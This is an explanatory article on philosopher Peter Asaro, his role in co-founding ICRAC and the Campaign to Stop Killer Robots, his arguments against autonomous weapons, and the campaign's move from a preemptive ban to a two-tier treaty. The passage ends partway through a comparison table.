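# Peter Asaro and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

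## Who is Peter Asaro, and how did his group help to found the campaign?

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology and a professor of media studies at The New School, a university in New York. In 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who wanted governments to agree on limits for armed robots. ICRAC was later one of the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has pressed for a treaty against autonomous weapons since its launch in London in April 2013. The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots and has 270 member organisations, according to Human Rights Watch, another of its founders.

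An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone also flies without a crew, but a person watches its video feed and controls its weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *growing international movement against killer robots* (2017), the armed drones over Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen depended on a person to make the final decision to fire. In 2013 the campaign called a weapon that needs no such person a "fully autonomous weapon", or more popularly a "killer robot". Some weapons were already close to fully autonomous. The Royal Navy's Phalanx system can run in an automatic mode against incoming missiles, though a British defence ministry spokesperson quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* said that a human operator oversees the entire engagement.

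The debate over autonomous weapons draws on international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Much of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, one of which banned blinding lasers in 1995. CCW member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and they decide by consensus.

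Asaro studied at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which awarded him master's degrees in computer science and philosophy and a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. According to his ICRAC profile, he has also worked on machine learning and robot vision, partly for a company called Iguana Robotics, and helped design the language interface of Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering program. When the campaign later offered him to journalists, it listed him as a technical expert, which is accurate but leaves out his training in philosophy.

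### Sheffield and Berlin

ICRAC's other founders were Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist in Sheffield, and Robert Sparrow, an ethicist at Monash University in Australia. The four had read one another's papers and found they shared a worry. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them by electronic link. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled that autonomous weapons had featured in the planning documents of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but governments had held no international discussion of the ethical and humanitarian problems.

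The founders' response was a short text, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), which called on the international community to begin urgent discussion of an arms control regime for military robots. It proposed five matters for that discussion:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, since machines should not make the decision to kill people;
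- limits on the range and weapons of unmanned systems that keep a "man in the loop", and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using robot space weapons.

This agenda is wider than the campaign's. It includes drones, nuclear arms and space weapons, and only its second point became the coalition's demand in 2013. It is also cautious, because the founders asked states to consider a prohibition but did not yet demand one.

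A year later, ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin on limiting both remotely operated and autonomous armed systems, where a larger group drew up a statement. ICRAC's website dates the statement's endorsement to October 2010, but the founders' own account gives September. Moral Machines' blog post *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) quoted the text on 25 September and placed the workshop in "this past week".

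The Berlin Statement said that a future regime should prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots. Remotely operated systems would stay legal, with limits on their range, payload, endurance and numbers, and on how small an armed machine could be. These rules rested on the principle that machines must not decide on the use of force, and that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. A note to the text applied this principle to decisions to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, to open fighting between military units, and to start a war. The statement allowed some exceptions where automation had long been customary or where there was a compelling case that it protected human life from immediate threats, which would presumably permit systems like Phalanx.

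Twenty-one participants, including Asaro and the other three founders, signed the Berlin Statement. It passed by majority vote. ICRAC acknowledged that participants disagreed over the wording and the underlying ethics and strategy, and that some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Asaro and the 20 other signatories believed in 2010, but it does not show that specialists in the field agreed.

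### From scholars to a coalition

Academic papers and a signed statement did not move governments. Sharkey, who had been talking to the press about robot weapons since 2007, said that most of the time it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) records Asaro's closing remarks at the campaign's first conference. He said that when the founders thought about what ICRAC should look like in 2009, they had the Mine Ban Treaty in mind and understood that it would take "a bunch of NGOs" to make progress, but had only a sketchy idea of what NGOs were or how the process might work.

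The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlawed antipersonnel landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, had pushed for it and shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with Jody Williams, one of the campaign's leaders. Asaro may have simplified the story a little in memory, since he was speaking at a celebration and the 2009 mission statement does not mention other organisations. But the next steps fit his account, and the people who took them were largely veterans of the landmine campaign.

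Richard Moyes, who had worked on the landmine and cluster munition bans, was the first to approach ICRAC. He was by then at Article 36, a small British group that works on legal controls over weapons, and he told other organisations about ICRAC's concerns. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC to discuss how international humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, and the two began to work together. Human Rights Watch had led the landmine coalition and, unlike ICRAC's professors, had a full-time arms division.

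The next month Article 36 issued its own call for a ban. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes based the call on a comparison with landmines. A mine responds with force to a signal, the pressure of a foot, and an autonomous robot would respond the same way to a shape on an infrared sensor. Bolton, Nash and Moyes described both as "killing by machine" in a passage that Bobillier reprinted for a Red Cross teaching casebook. The casebook dates the call to 5 March 2012.

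Based on this text, Article 36 has described itself as the first NGO to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. This claim can be reconciled with ICRAC's 2009 proposal, which asked states to start talks in which a prohibition would be one item of five, because Article 36 demanded the ban itself. The Berlin Statement is harder to reconcile with the claim because it said that autonomous weapons should be prohibited, though it represented the views of 21 individuals after a divided vote and not those of an organisation. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* credits the earlier work, describing the 2012 call as "building on" that of ICRAC's scientists and scholars.

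An earlier campaign also weakens Article 36's claim to have been first. In March 2008 a London anti-landmine group called Landmine Action was already campaigning for a treaty ban on robots that could kill on their own, according to a wire story that survives in The Rag Blog's *Group Protests Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). That was four years before Article 36 asked for a ban and a year before ICRAC existed. Engadget's *British group campaigns against autonomous death-bots* quotes Landmine Action's spokesman, Richard Moyes, who went on to co-write the 2012 call. Article 36 can still claim to have been first among the groups that formed the coalition. There was little rivalry among the groups involved. *Killer Robots*, a policy paper Article 36 published in April 2013, states that Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, and ICRAC lists all three people who wrote the 2012 call as members.

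The coalition dates from October 2012. In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham recalls that Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and that the group agreed to set up a campaign. Altmann and colleagues place the meeting in New York and name six organisations: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament body. The campaign's launch press release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), gives the date as 19 October and the number of organisations as seven. Neither account lists the individuals who attended.

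On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The 50-page report concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to meet key requirements of the laws of war in the most common battlefield conditions, and that it would be unclear who was accountable for what they did. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the directive would for up to ten years generally allow the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force, though senior officials could waive the restriction.

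The report came out only two days before the directive, too soon to have produced it. Campaigners also read the directive differently. Human Rights Watch thought it amounted to the world's first moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and took it to require a human "in the loop" for the time being. Article 36 pointed to the directive's actual phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much looser, and noted that the directive did not rule such weapons out. Altmann and colleagues date the start of serious discussion among governmental bodies from that week, when a human rights organisation and the Pentagon both published on the subject.

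### London, April 2013

The campaign introduced itself to other NGOs on 22 April 2013, at Amnesty International UK's offices in London. About 65 people from 30 groups came, most of them British. Williams reminded them that the landmine campaign had also held its first NGO conference in London, twenty years before. Steve Goose, who ran the arms division at Human Rights Watch, laid out the method they would copy: a wide coalition of NGOs, a core group of friendly governments, and work with the Red Cross and UN agencies. His model for banning a weapon before it had done any harm was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

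Brian Wood of Amnesty International doubted that the landmine precedent would carry over so easily. He pointed out that dozens of countries had made landmines, with fairly simple technology, whereas only a few were researching autonomous weapons. He named the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. A campaign would have to persuade those states to ban something they were trying to develop, and Wood thought it could do so only by changing how they saw their own interests. This is a serious difficulty, and the landmine campaign doesn't show how to overcome it.

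The public launch followed on 23 April. According to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), the day began with a news conference and moved to Parliament Square, where a talking robot named David Wreckham handed out bumper stickers. British NGOs delivered a letter to Prime Minister David Cameron, and campaigners then briefed members of both houses of Parliament.

The founding groups had divided the work. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition through Mary Wareham, who served as coordinator until March 2021. Article 36 hosted and organised the London launch. ICRAC supplied technical and ethical expertise and held one of nine seats on the steering committee, which made the campaign's decisions. Sharkey, one of five principal spokespersons, was ICRAC's public face and explained to the conference what the weapons were. Asaro had a smaller part, helping to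 run the workshop on ethics and giving one of the four closing speeches.

Asaro is therefore a founder of ICRAC, and ICRAC is a founder of the campaign. ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro read at the UN in May 2025, calls the group "a co-founding member", which is about right. Short biographies that describe him as the founder of the campaign leave out ICRAC's role and that of Human Rights Watch, which called the New York meeting and ran the coalition afterwards.

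Asaro was a vice-chair of ICRAC under Sharkey in 2013 and still held that office in February 2020, when Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) also introduced him as a spokesperson for the campaign. ICRAC now lists him as chair and as one of its three liaisons to Stop Killer Robots, and it lists Sharkey as emeritus chair. His university's page, The New School's *Peter Asaro*, calls him "Co-Chair" instead, but ICRAC is the better authority on its own officers. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* calls him "the campaign's Vice-Chair" in its notice of a peace prize that he was to accept in Rome on the coalition's behalf. That office is separate from his earlier one at ICRAC.

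## What case has Asaro made, and where has he made it?

Asaro (2012) gave the fullest version of his case in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, which he wrote for the International Review of the Red Cross a few months before the coalition formed. He argues that only a moral judgement about a particular killing can justify it. A machine cannot make that judgement, he says, because it is not a moral agent, so people must never delegate the authority to kill to a machine.

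### The moral argument

Asaro based the first step of his argument on the laws of war, which forbid attackers to target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes these laws and is separate from ICRAC, has published guidance with three tests for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to cause enough harm, the harm must follow in a single causal step, and the act must support one side in the war. Someone who fires on a soldier in self-defence against unlawful violence fails the third test. Asaro pointed out that soldiers can apply these tests only if they understand intentions, tactics and the local culture. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because neither the lives nor the military gain has a fixed value. He concluded that the law requires combatants to deliberate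 and gives them no formula.

Asaro made the same point about courts. In his view, due process includes a right to ask whether a rule fits one's case and to appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced judges and juries would take that right away, even if it made fewer mistakes.

The rest of Asaro's argument is meant to apply however well a machine performs. He separated the empirical question of whether a computer could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them. At every level of the military chain of command, a responsible person receives authority from a superior, who keeps a duty to supervise. In Asaro's view, a machine cannot bear responsibility, so nobody can pass this authority on to it.

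The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro's argument in the article covers autonomous systems, which he defined as those that carry out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. He did not think adding a person was enough, because an operator who has to approve a stream of targets at the press of a button, with little time or information, may be "no better than an automaton". The stricter standard, which campaigners came to call meaningful human control, requires a person to truly judge and direct the attack.

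Two American critics of a ban, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had already objected that this was a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answered that the principle is implicit in the laws of war, which assume that combatants are human. The laws do assume this, but that is weak evidence that they forbid non-human combatants, since their drafters had only human soldiers to address.

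Anderson and Waxman also thought that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive by small steps, which would make a ban unworkable. Asaro, writing as a historian of technology, replied that even the light bulb failed commercially many times and needed electrical utilities before people widely adopted it. He saw the small steps as a reason to draw a line early, before a series of tolerable changes led to an intolerable one. He also noted that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had made those weapons harder to sell profitably and to use without repercussions, though the treaties had not eliminated them.

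Asaro returned to the argument at the UN on 13 May 2025, speaking for ICRAC (Asaro, 2025, *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*). This version relied less on law and more on human dignity. He told diplomats that decisions about proportionality depend on what infrastructure is worth to a family or a country, and above all on the value of human lives. He argued that these values are not numbers, that a programmer who turns them into numbers does so arbitrarily, and that one who lets an algorithm learn them from data has abdicated responsibility for them. He concluded that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

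He gave a separate argument against designing machines to target people. He argued that the purpose of force in war is to remove a threat, and killing an enemy is only a means to that end. Designing a machine to find and strike people makes killing them the goal, and its designers have in effect "pre-authorized" the deaths.

The point about pre-authorisation is the statement's best answer to a possible defence of autonomous weapons, that a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target has already made a human judgement. Such a commander judges before anyone knows who will be there. But this is also true when the target is a tank with a crew inside, and by 2025 Asaro accepted that regulated systems might target military vehicles on their own, reasoning that the deaths of the people inside are not the aim. His 2012 article had demanded a considered human decision about the lives at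 stake "in each and every use of force". The later position is easier to negotiate but gives up part of that principle.

### Accountability, escalation and police use

Asaro has always added practical arguments to the moral one, and the first concerns accountability. If operators cannot predict what a weapon will do, a court will struggle to find that they had the criminal intent a war crime requires, and their commanders may escape blame too. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, took this problem seriously. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) proposed that states could assign responsibility before using a weapon and record every lethal operation for later review. New rules might close at least some of the gap in accountability, but they could not answer the moral objection.

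Asaro also argues that automated weapons could start or widen a war that no government had chosen. The 2012 article compared this to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones average. He developed the argument further in the Carnegie Council conversation, *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (Woodson, 2020), where he imagined two countries whose automated border defences run into each other and begin fighting. A government under attack might not know whether its neighbour had ordered the strike, lost control of a machine or been hacked.

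He expected arms races for a similar reason. States would buy the weapons for fear of being left behind, and rivals could no longer judge each other's strength because nobody would know how well the weapons worked. He also worried that autonomous vessels might undermine nuclear deterrence by following missile submarines for years and destroying them on command.

In 2012 Asaro extended the principle beyond war to policing, crowd control, borders and prisons. In 2020 he gave an example from the Arab Spring. By his account, the Egyptian military refused an order to attack protesters in Tahrir Square, while a robot would have obeyed.

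These are predictions, and some also apply to remotely piloted weapons. People can hack a drone, and drones already make using force politically easier. Asaro told Woodson that the risks "together overwhelmingly argue in favor of a ban", but a government could accept that most of these risks are real and still prefer regulation.

### Different arguments for different audiences

Asaro ran the London ethics workshop with Miriam Struyk of IKV Pax Christi. In his report on it, which Wareham printed in the proceedings, he compared three ways of making the case, including arguments from consequences and from rights. Arguing that dangerous systems would probably spread would leave campaigners debating probabilities with people who expected the weapons to protect civilians. Asaro reported that it was "stronger to use a rights-based framework", in which letting a machine revoke someone's right to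 life is wrong whatever the casualty figures. He was summarising a group discussion, so the judgement was not necessarily his alone, but it is consistent with his article.

The third approach was for military audiences. Officers see their work as a profession with its own virtues, and the idea that a computer could replace them threatens that view. Asaro called this approach a good strategy as well as a good argument.

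Workshop participants also raised difficulties. They asked whether a machine that fired tear gas or detained people would violate rights, and Asaro thought it would. Weapons that shoot down missiles were a harder case, and he suggested that treaty negotiators might have to settle it. Some participants worried that by opposing only autonomous weapons, the campaign would seem to approve of drones. Asaro replied that people could oppose autonomous weapons and also oppose drones on other grounds.

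Asaro also argued that a ban would help industry. In *We Can Now Build Autonomous Killing Machines*, an excerpt kept by Stanford CIS, the Stanford Law School centre where he was an affiliate, he says it would let robotics companies work "without worrying that their products may be used in ways that threaten civilians".

### Could accurate machines save civilians?

The most serious objection comes from people who share Asaro's concern for civilians. In his closing speech in London, Asaro mentioned a recent panel with Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and undersold Arkin's argument by saying that it "hasn't developed much".

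In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written later in 2013, Arkin argued that human soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, frustration or poor training, and that more than a century of humanitarian law has not stopped them. A robot, he wrote, has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. It need not feel anger or panic, and it may have better sensors than a person and combine information faster. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin thought had contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers might even report their crimes.

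Arkin argued that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, they would save innocent lives, and armies might have a moral duty to use them. He compared this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies should use precision-guided bombs in cities. His research, which the US Army partly funded, had produced a prototype tested only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium while research continued but thought a ban premature. In a later exchange, he limited the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states.

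The United States made the case to other governments in Geneva in April 2018. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) listed five ways to reduce harm to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves;
- software that helps commanders notice civilians;
- better estimates of what an attack will do;
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets;
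- machines that reduce the need for troops to fire at once in self-defence.

The paper's best-known example was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it with hundreds of bombs over seven years, then destroyed it with a handful of laser-guided ones. The paper concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it. In September 2020, the United States repeated the list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), which proposed that the CCW's expert group begin by cataloguing examples.

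Most of these examples do not need an autonomous weapon in Asaro's sense. Software that estimates damage or searches video for civilians leaves the decision with a person, and so do many guided missiles, which home in on a target the operator intended to hit. This supports his first reply, that better technology should go into weapons people still control. In 2012 he wrote that if a system can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, it should be used to advise the soldier. In a stricter version that he described to Woodson, a gun would not fire when someone aimed it at a civilian.

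That addresses better sensors, and remote control can address the soldier's fear, since the operator is not in danger. Remote control does not help where communications fail or where a person is too slow. And if the machine alone proved more accurate than the machine and a person together, insisting on the person would lead to more civilian deaths, which Asaro's principle commits him to accepting. Even Robert Sparrow, his fellow founder of ICRAC, argued in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still found such targeting unethical.

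Asaro's second reply is to count total harm. Precision makes it cheaper to destroy each target, so armed forces attack more targets. In an invented example, an air force attacks 100 targets and kills an average of 5 civilians at each, or 500 in all. It then buys a more accurate weapon that kills only 1 civilian per target, but the weapon is so cheap to use that the air force attacks 1,000 targets and kills 1,000 civilians, twice as many as before. Total deaths rise whenever the number of targets grows by a larger factor than deaths per target shrink.

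The example shows that a lower rate of harm per attack can still mean more harm overall, but not that this has happened or that autonomous weapons would cause it. It also leaves out whether the extra attacks shorten the war and what the air force would have done without the new weapon.

Asaro told Woodson that it did happen when the US military switched from unguided to guided bombs. He said the cost per target fell about tenfold and "targeting lists grew ten times", but he cited no source and did not say which wars he was comparing. The 2018 US paper supports the first half of the claim, since it also states that accurate weapons hit a target with fewer bombs, but it doesn't cover the length of target lists. The tenfold figure is so far best treated as Asaro's own estimate. He didn't claim to know the effect on civilians, and said one would have to "do the math".

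The second reply is also hard to reconcile with the first. People chose the targets for those guided bombs, so human control did not keep the lists short. Better sensors in human-controlled weapons could lengthen the lists again. Autonomy might make the problem worse by removing the need for people to examine each target, but the bombing history cannot show that.

### Interviews, the UN and Google

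The campaign's launch brought Asaro a run of press interviews. On 30 April 2013, Rolling Stone quoted him on how autonomous weapons change "the requirements for human responsibility in making decisions to kill" (the passage is preserved in Stanford CIS's *The Point of No Return*). Moon (2013) interviewed him for a robotics podcast on 17 May and, in *Autonomous lethal weapons with Peter Asaro*, described him as urging scientists to sign a call for a ban. On 30 May, The Daily Beast (2013) quoted his warning that competing autonomous systems "can escalate quickly and unpredictably".

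He also spoke to diplomats, and a May 2018 press report said he had testified before the UN about autonomous weapons. On the day of his 2025 ethics statement, he read a second statement for ICRAC, on technology. It warned that autonomous weapons were likely to cause more civilian harm and were difficult to test, and that private companies were speeding up their production and promotion.

His best-documented work with technology workers concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. More than 3,100 Google employees had objected to the company's part in it. In May 2018 ICRAC published its *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, addressed to Google's leaders, which asked the company to end the contract and promise not to develop military technology. The letter also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford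 CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, which names Asaro as one of the letter's three authors. The others were Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee at the University of California, San Diego. The three also wrote a Guardian article, *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, which an Italian mailing-list post, *Google deve sospendere i suoi programmi di IA militare* (2018), dates to 16 May.

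More than 90 academics had signed the letter when it came out. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract* (2018) reported nearly 300 signatories on 15 May, and ICRAC (2018) listed 1,179 by 25 June. On 7 June Google published principles pledging not to develop AI weapons, but said it would still work with the military. Casilli (2018), who signed the letter, presents this as following "our joint action" in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. The letter may have added pressure, but Google employees had been protesting since the month before it came out and some had resigned, so they deserve more of the credit.

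Project Maven is also a hard case for Asaro's argument. The US paper of April 2018 cited it as a way to help analysts search more video and concentrate on work that needs human judgement, which is close to the assistance Asaro had recommended in 2012. The Guardian article treated it as a contribution to programmes that "advance the development of autonomous weapons". Since people were still making the decisions, the objection depended on the drone strikes the project served and on where the technology might lead.

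### Did Heyns rely on him?

In June 2013 the technology site Motherboard claimed that Heyns "drew heavily on Asaro's research and his organization's agenda" in reaching his conclusions. Robohub's *Meet the man behind the push to ban killer robots* (2013) reproduces the wording. Readers can check the claim against Heyns's report.

Seven of the 92 footnotes in Heyns's report cite Asaro. Four refer to the 2012 article, which Heyns had seen while it was still forthcoming, and three to a 2008 paper on whether a robot war could be just. Ten footnotes cite Peter Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robots, seven cite Gary Marchant, who co-wrote a paper on how to govern such robots, and six cite Arkin. One of the Asaro footnotes is for the argument that states should avoid any technology that makes war less deadly, because it also makes war easier to start. Heyns went on to reject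 that argument.

Heyns relied more on Asaro in the section on taking people out of the decision to kill. He named Asaro as the source of the argument that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision, and that deaths without one are arbitrary. Heyns did not fully adopt this argument, but he called the underlying question, whether machines may decide to kill at all, "an overriding consideration".

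"Heavily" is too strong for the report as a whole, and the claim about ICRAC's agenda is even weaker. ICRAC appears in only one footnote, as a group formed to promote a ban, and Heyns asked states for national moratoria rather than a ban.

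## How did the demand for a preemptive ban change?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch press release, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. The campaign now wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The campaign made most of this change in 2019 and early 2020.

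### A ban before the weapons existed

Campaigners wanted a ban before any army had the weapons because they expected it to be too late afterwards. At the launch conference, whose proceedings Wareham compiled, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that stopping the weapons would become almost impossible once governments had invested in them and included them in war plans. He also expected governments to add crude software to existing weapons and rush them into service. Participants in the legal workshop considered whether later machines might protect civilians, but they applied the precautionary principle and argued that states should not wait to find out. That position is reasonable if the weapons would be hard to withdraw, but it gives up any benefit they might have brought.

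The campaigners took as their model the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) ranks the protocol among the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament, along with an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets. The ICRC argues that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons.

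The precedent only partly fits autonomous weapons. The protocol identifies a weapon by the injury it is designed to cause, so armies could keep developing lasers for use against equipment. Autonomy is a way of operating that many kinds of weapon can have. Goose acknowledged in 2013 that the campaign was trying to stop "a new method of warfare" as well as a new weapon. Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) states that these weapons are not a "class" like landmines or drones, because the term could apply to any system set to operate autonomously.

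Landmines are a closer precedent in one respect. The ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and Article 36 had already made that comparison in 2012. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. The Mine Ban Treaty then outlawed antipersonnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The two-tier approach divides autonomous weapons similarly. However, the mine ban came after mines had harmed a great many civilians, so it was not preemptive.

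The London workshops left several questions open:

- **Definition.** The legal workshop thought it premature to define a fully autonomous weapon, because negotiators usually settle definitions last.
- **Missile defence.** Systems that shoot down missiles aimed at ships were highly autonomous, but the technical workshop found them useful and acceptable.
- **Policing.** Participants asked whether the ban should cover police forces and non-lethal weapons, and the legal workshop favoured a broad scope.
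- **The limit of human control.** The technical workshop agreed that people must control attacks but could not say how much control was enough.

The press release also left the last question open. The coalition opposed weapons that attack "without any human intervention" in one passage and weapons that operate "without human supervision" in another. A ship's gun that fires automatically while an operator watches might fit the first description but not the second. In its own entry in the same document, ICRAC supported a ban on "armed robots with autonomous targeting capability". That wording is broader still, because a weapon may have the capability and never use it.

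### From a ban to a standard of control

The idea of human control, which later replaced the simple ban, was already present in London. Goose said that a person must always be "meaningfully involved in or in control of" decisions to target and fire. Thomas Nash of Article 36, reporting on another workshop, spoke of meaningful and accountable human control over every individual attack. In 2013 campaigners gave this principle as a reason for the ban, and by 2019 they wanted to write it into the treaty.

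On 27 March 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) asked CCW states to prohibit weapons that can select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to adopt such control as a general principle. The details followed in November, in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, prepared the paper with her students. It would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor data, and it proposed three kinds of obligation:

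- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- prohibitions on weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, such as those too complex for their users to understand;
- "positive obligations", or rules to make sure that people control all the other weapons in the treaty's scope.

The paper divided control into parts that negotiators could turn into rules. Operators need to understand the weapon and the place where it will work, and they need time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, give its operator relevant information and let a person intervene after activation. States can also limit how long it runs, how large an area it covers and what it may attack. None of these measures is enough on its own to make control meaningful.

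In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of answers to common questions, Docherty (2020) explained why the campaign preferred "control" to the American term "judgment". A person can exercise judgment without being able to act on it, whereas control includes the power to direct the machine. She also answered the complaint that "meaningful" is too vague for a treaty by pointing out that courts already apply standards such as "effective control". Courts have had years to work out what those standards mean, though, and states would be negotiating this one while they disagree about it.

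The campaign also became stricter about weapons that target people. In November 2019 it suggested that a treaty "could" prohibit them even when they operate under meaningful human control. By February 2020 Docherty had listed this as one of two main prohibitions. The idea came from an August 2019 paper on "target profiles" by Richard Moyes of Article 36. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data, such as heat, shape or weight, that a weapon treats as a target. Adding a human supervisor might have made a weapon that targets people acceptable under the 2013 demand, but not under the new policy.

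Docherty denied that regulating some weapons would weaken the prohibition on others. She argued that the rules would cover weapons that are acceptable in design but dangerous in use, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons could miss. That is an advantage, but campaigners had worried in 2013 about seeming to approve of whatever they did not oppose, and a treaty with detailed rules for permitted weapons makes that approval explicit.

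On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended a similar treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the use of autonomous weapons against people. States would regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and by requiring human supervision with time to intervene. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* called the position a significant development, partly because it combined prohibitions with regulation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that the position drew on the views of both advocacy groups and the US government. He expected the debate to move on to what words like "unpredictable" mean.

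The campaign had published its two prohibitions more than a year earlier, so it did not copy them from the ICRC's position. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as warships and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The campaign has not committed to either restriction, though it wants users to understand the weapon and to limit where and for how long it operates. Its treaty would also cover policing, which the ICRC's 2026 paper does not cover.

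The coalition kept the same policy after it shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots in 2021. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), its guide for policymakers, repeats the general duty, the prohibitions and the positive obligations. In 2013 the campaign had used "fully autonomous weapons" for everything it wanted to ban. On its current policy page, it uses the phrase only for systems that do not allow meaningful human control, and it treats weapons that target people as a separate prohibited group.

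The word "preemptive" disappeared around the same time. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was working to "preemptively ban" the weapons. Its *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons annual meeting* (2019), of 14 November, introduced the campaign in almost the same words but said it was working "with urgency to prohibit" them. In that month's treaty paper, "preemptive" appears only in a footnote, in the title of an older report. The 2021 guide urged states to act before the use of autonomous weapons "proliferates", and in June 2022 Stop Killer Robots (2022) wrote that autonomy in weapons was "no longer a new phenomenon".

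The campaign does not seem to have announced or explained this change. It probably follows from the treaty's new scope, since a treaty that covers ships' missile defences can't be wholly preemptive when navies already have them. Campaigners and the ICRC still apply the preemptive reasoning to the prohibition on targeting people, hoping to act before such weapons are common.

### Four weapons under both demands

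The table compares how the two demands apply to four weapons. Its entries depend on four assumptions: an operator supervises the missile defence, the munition finds a tank on its own after launch, the drone in the third row attacks people without human approval, and a pilot chooses every target for the weapon in the last row.

| Weapon | Demand of April 2013 | Two-tier approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | **Unclear**: it fires without a further order, but a person supervises it | Allowed, with rules |
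| Munition that seeks tanks | Banned, on the wording of the demand | Allowed if predictable and supervised; **unclear** how large an area or how long a search |
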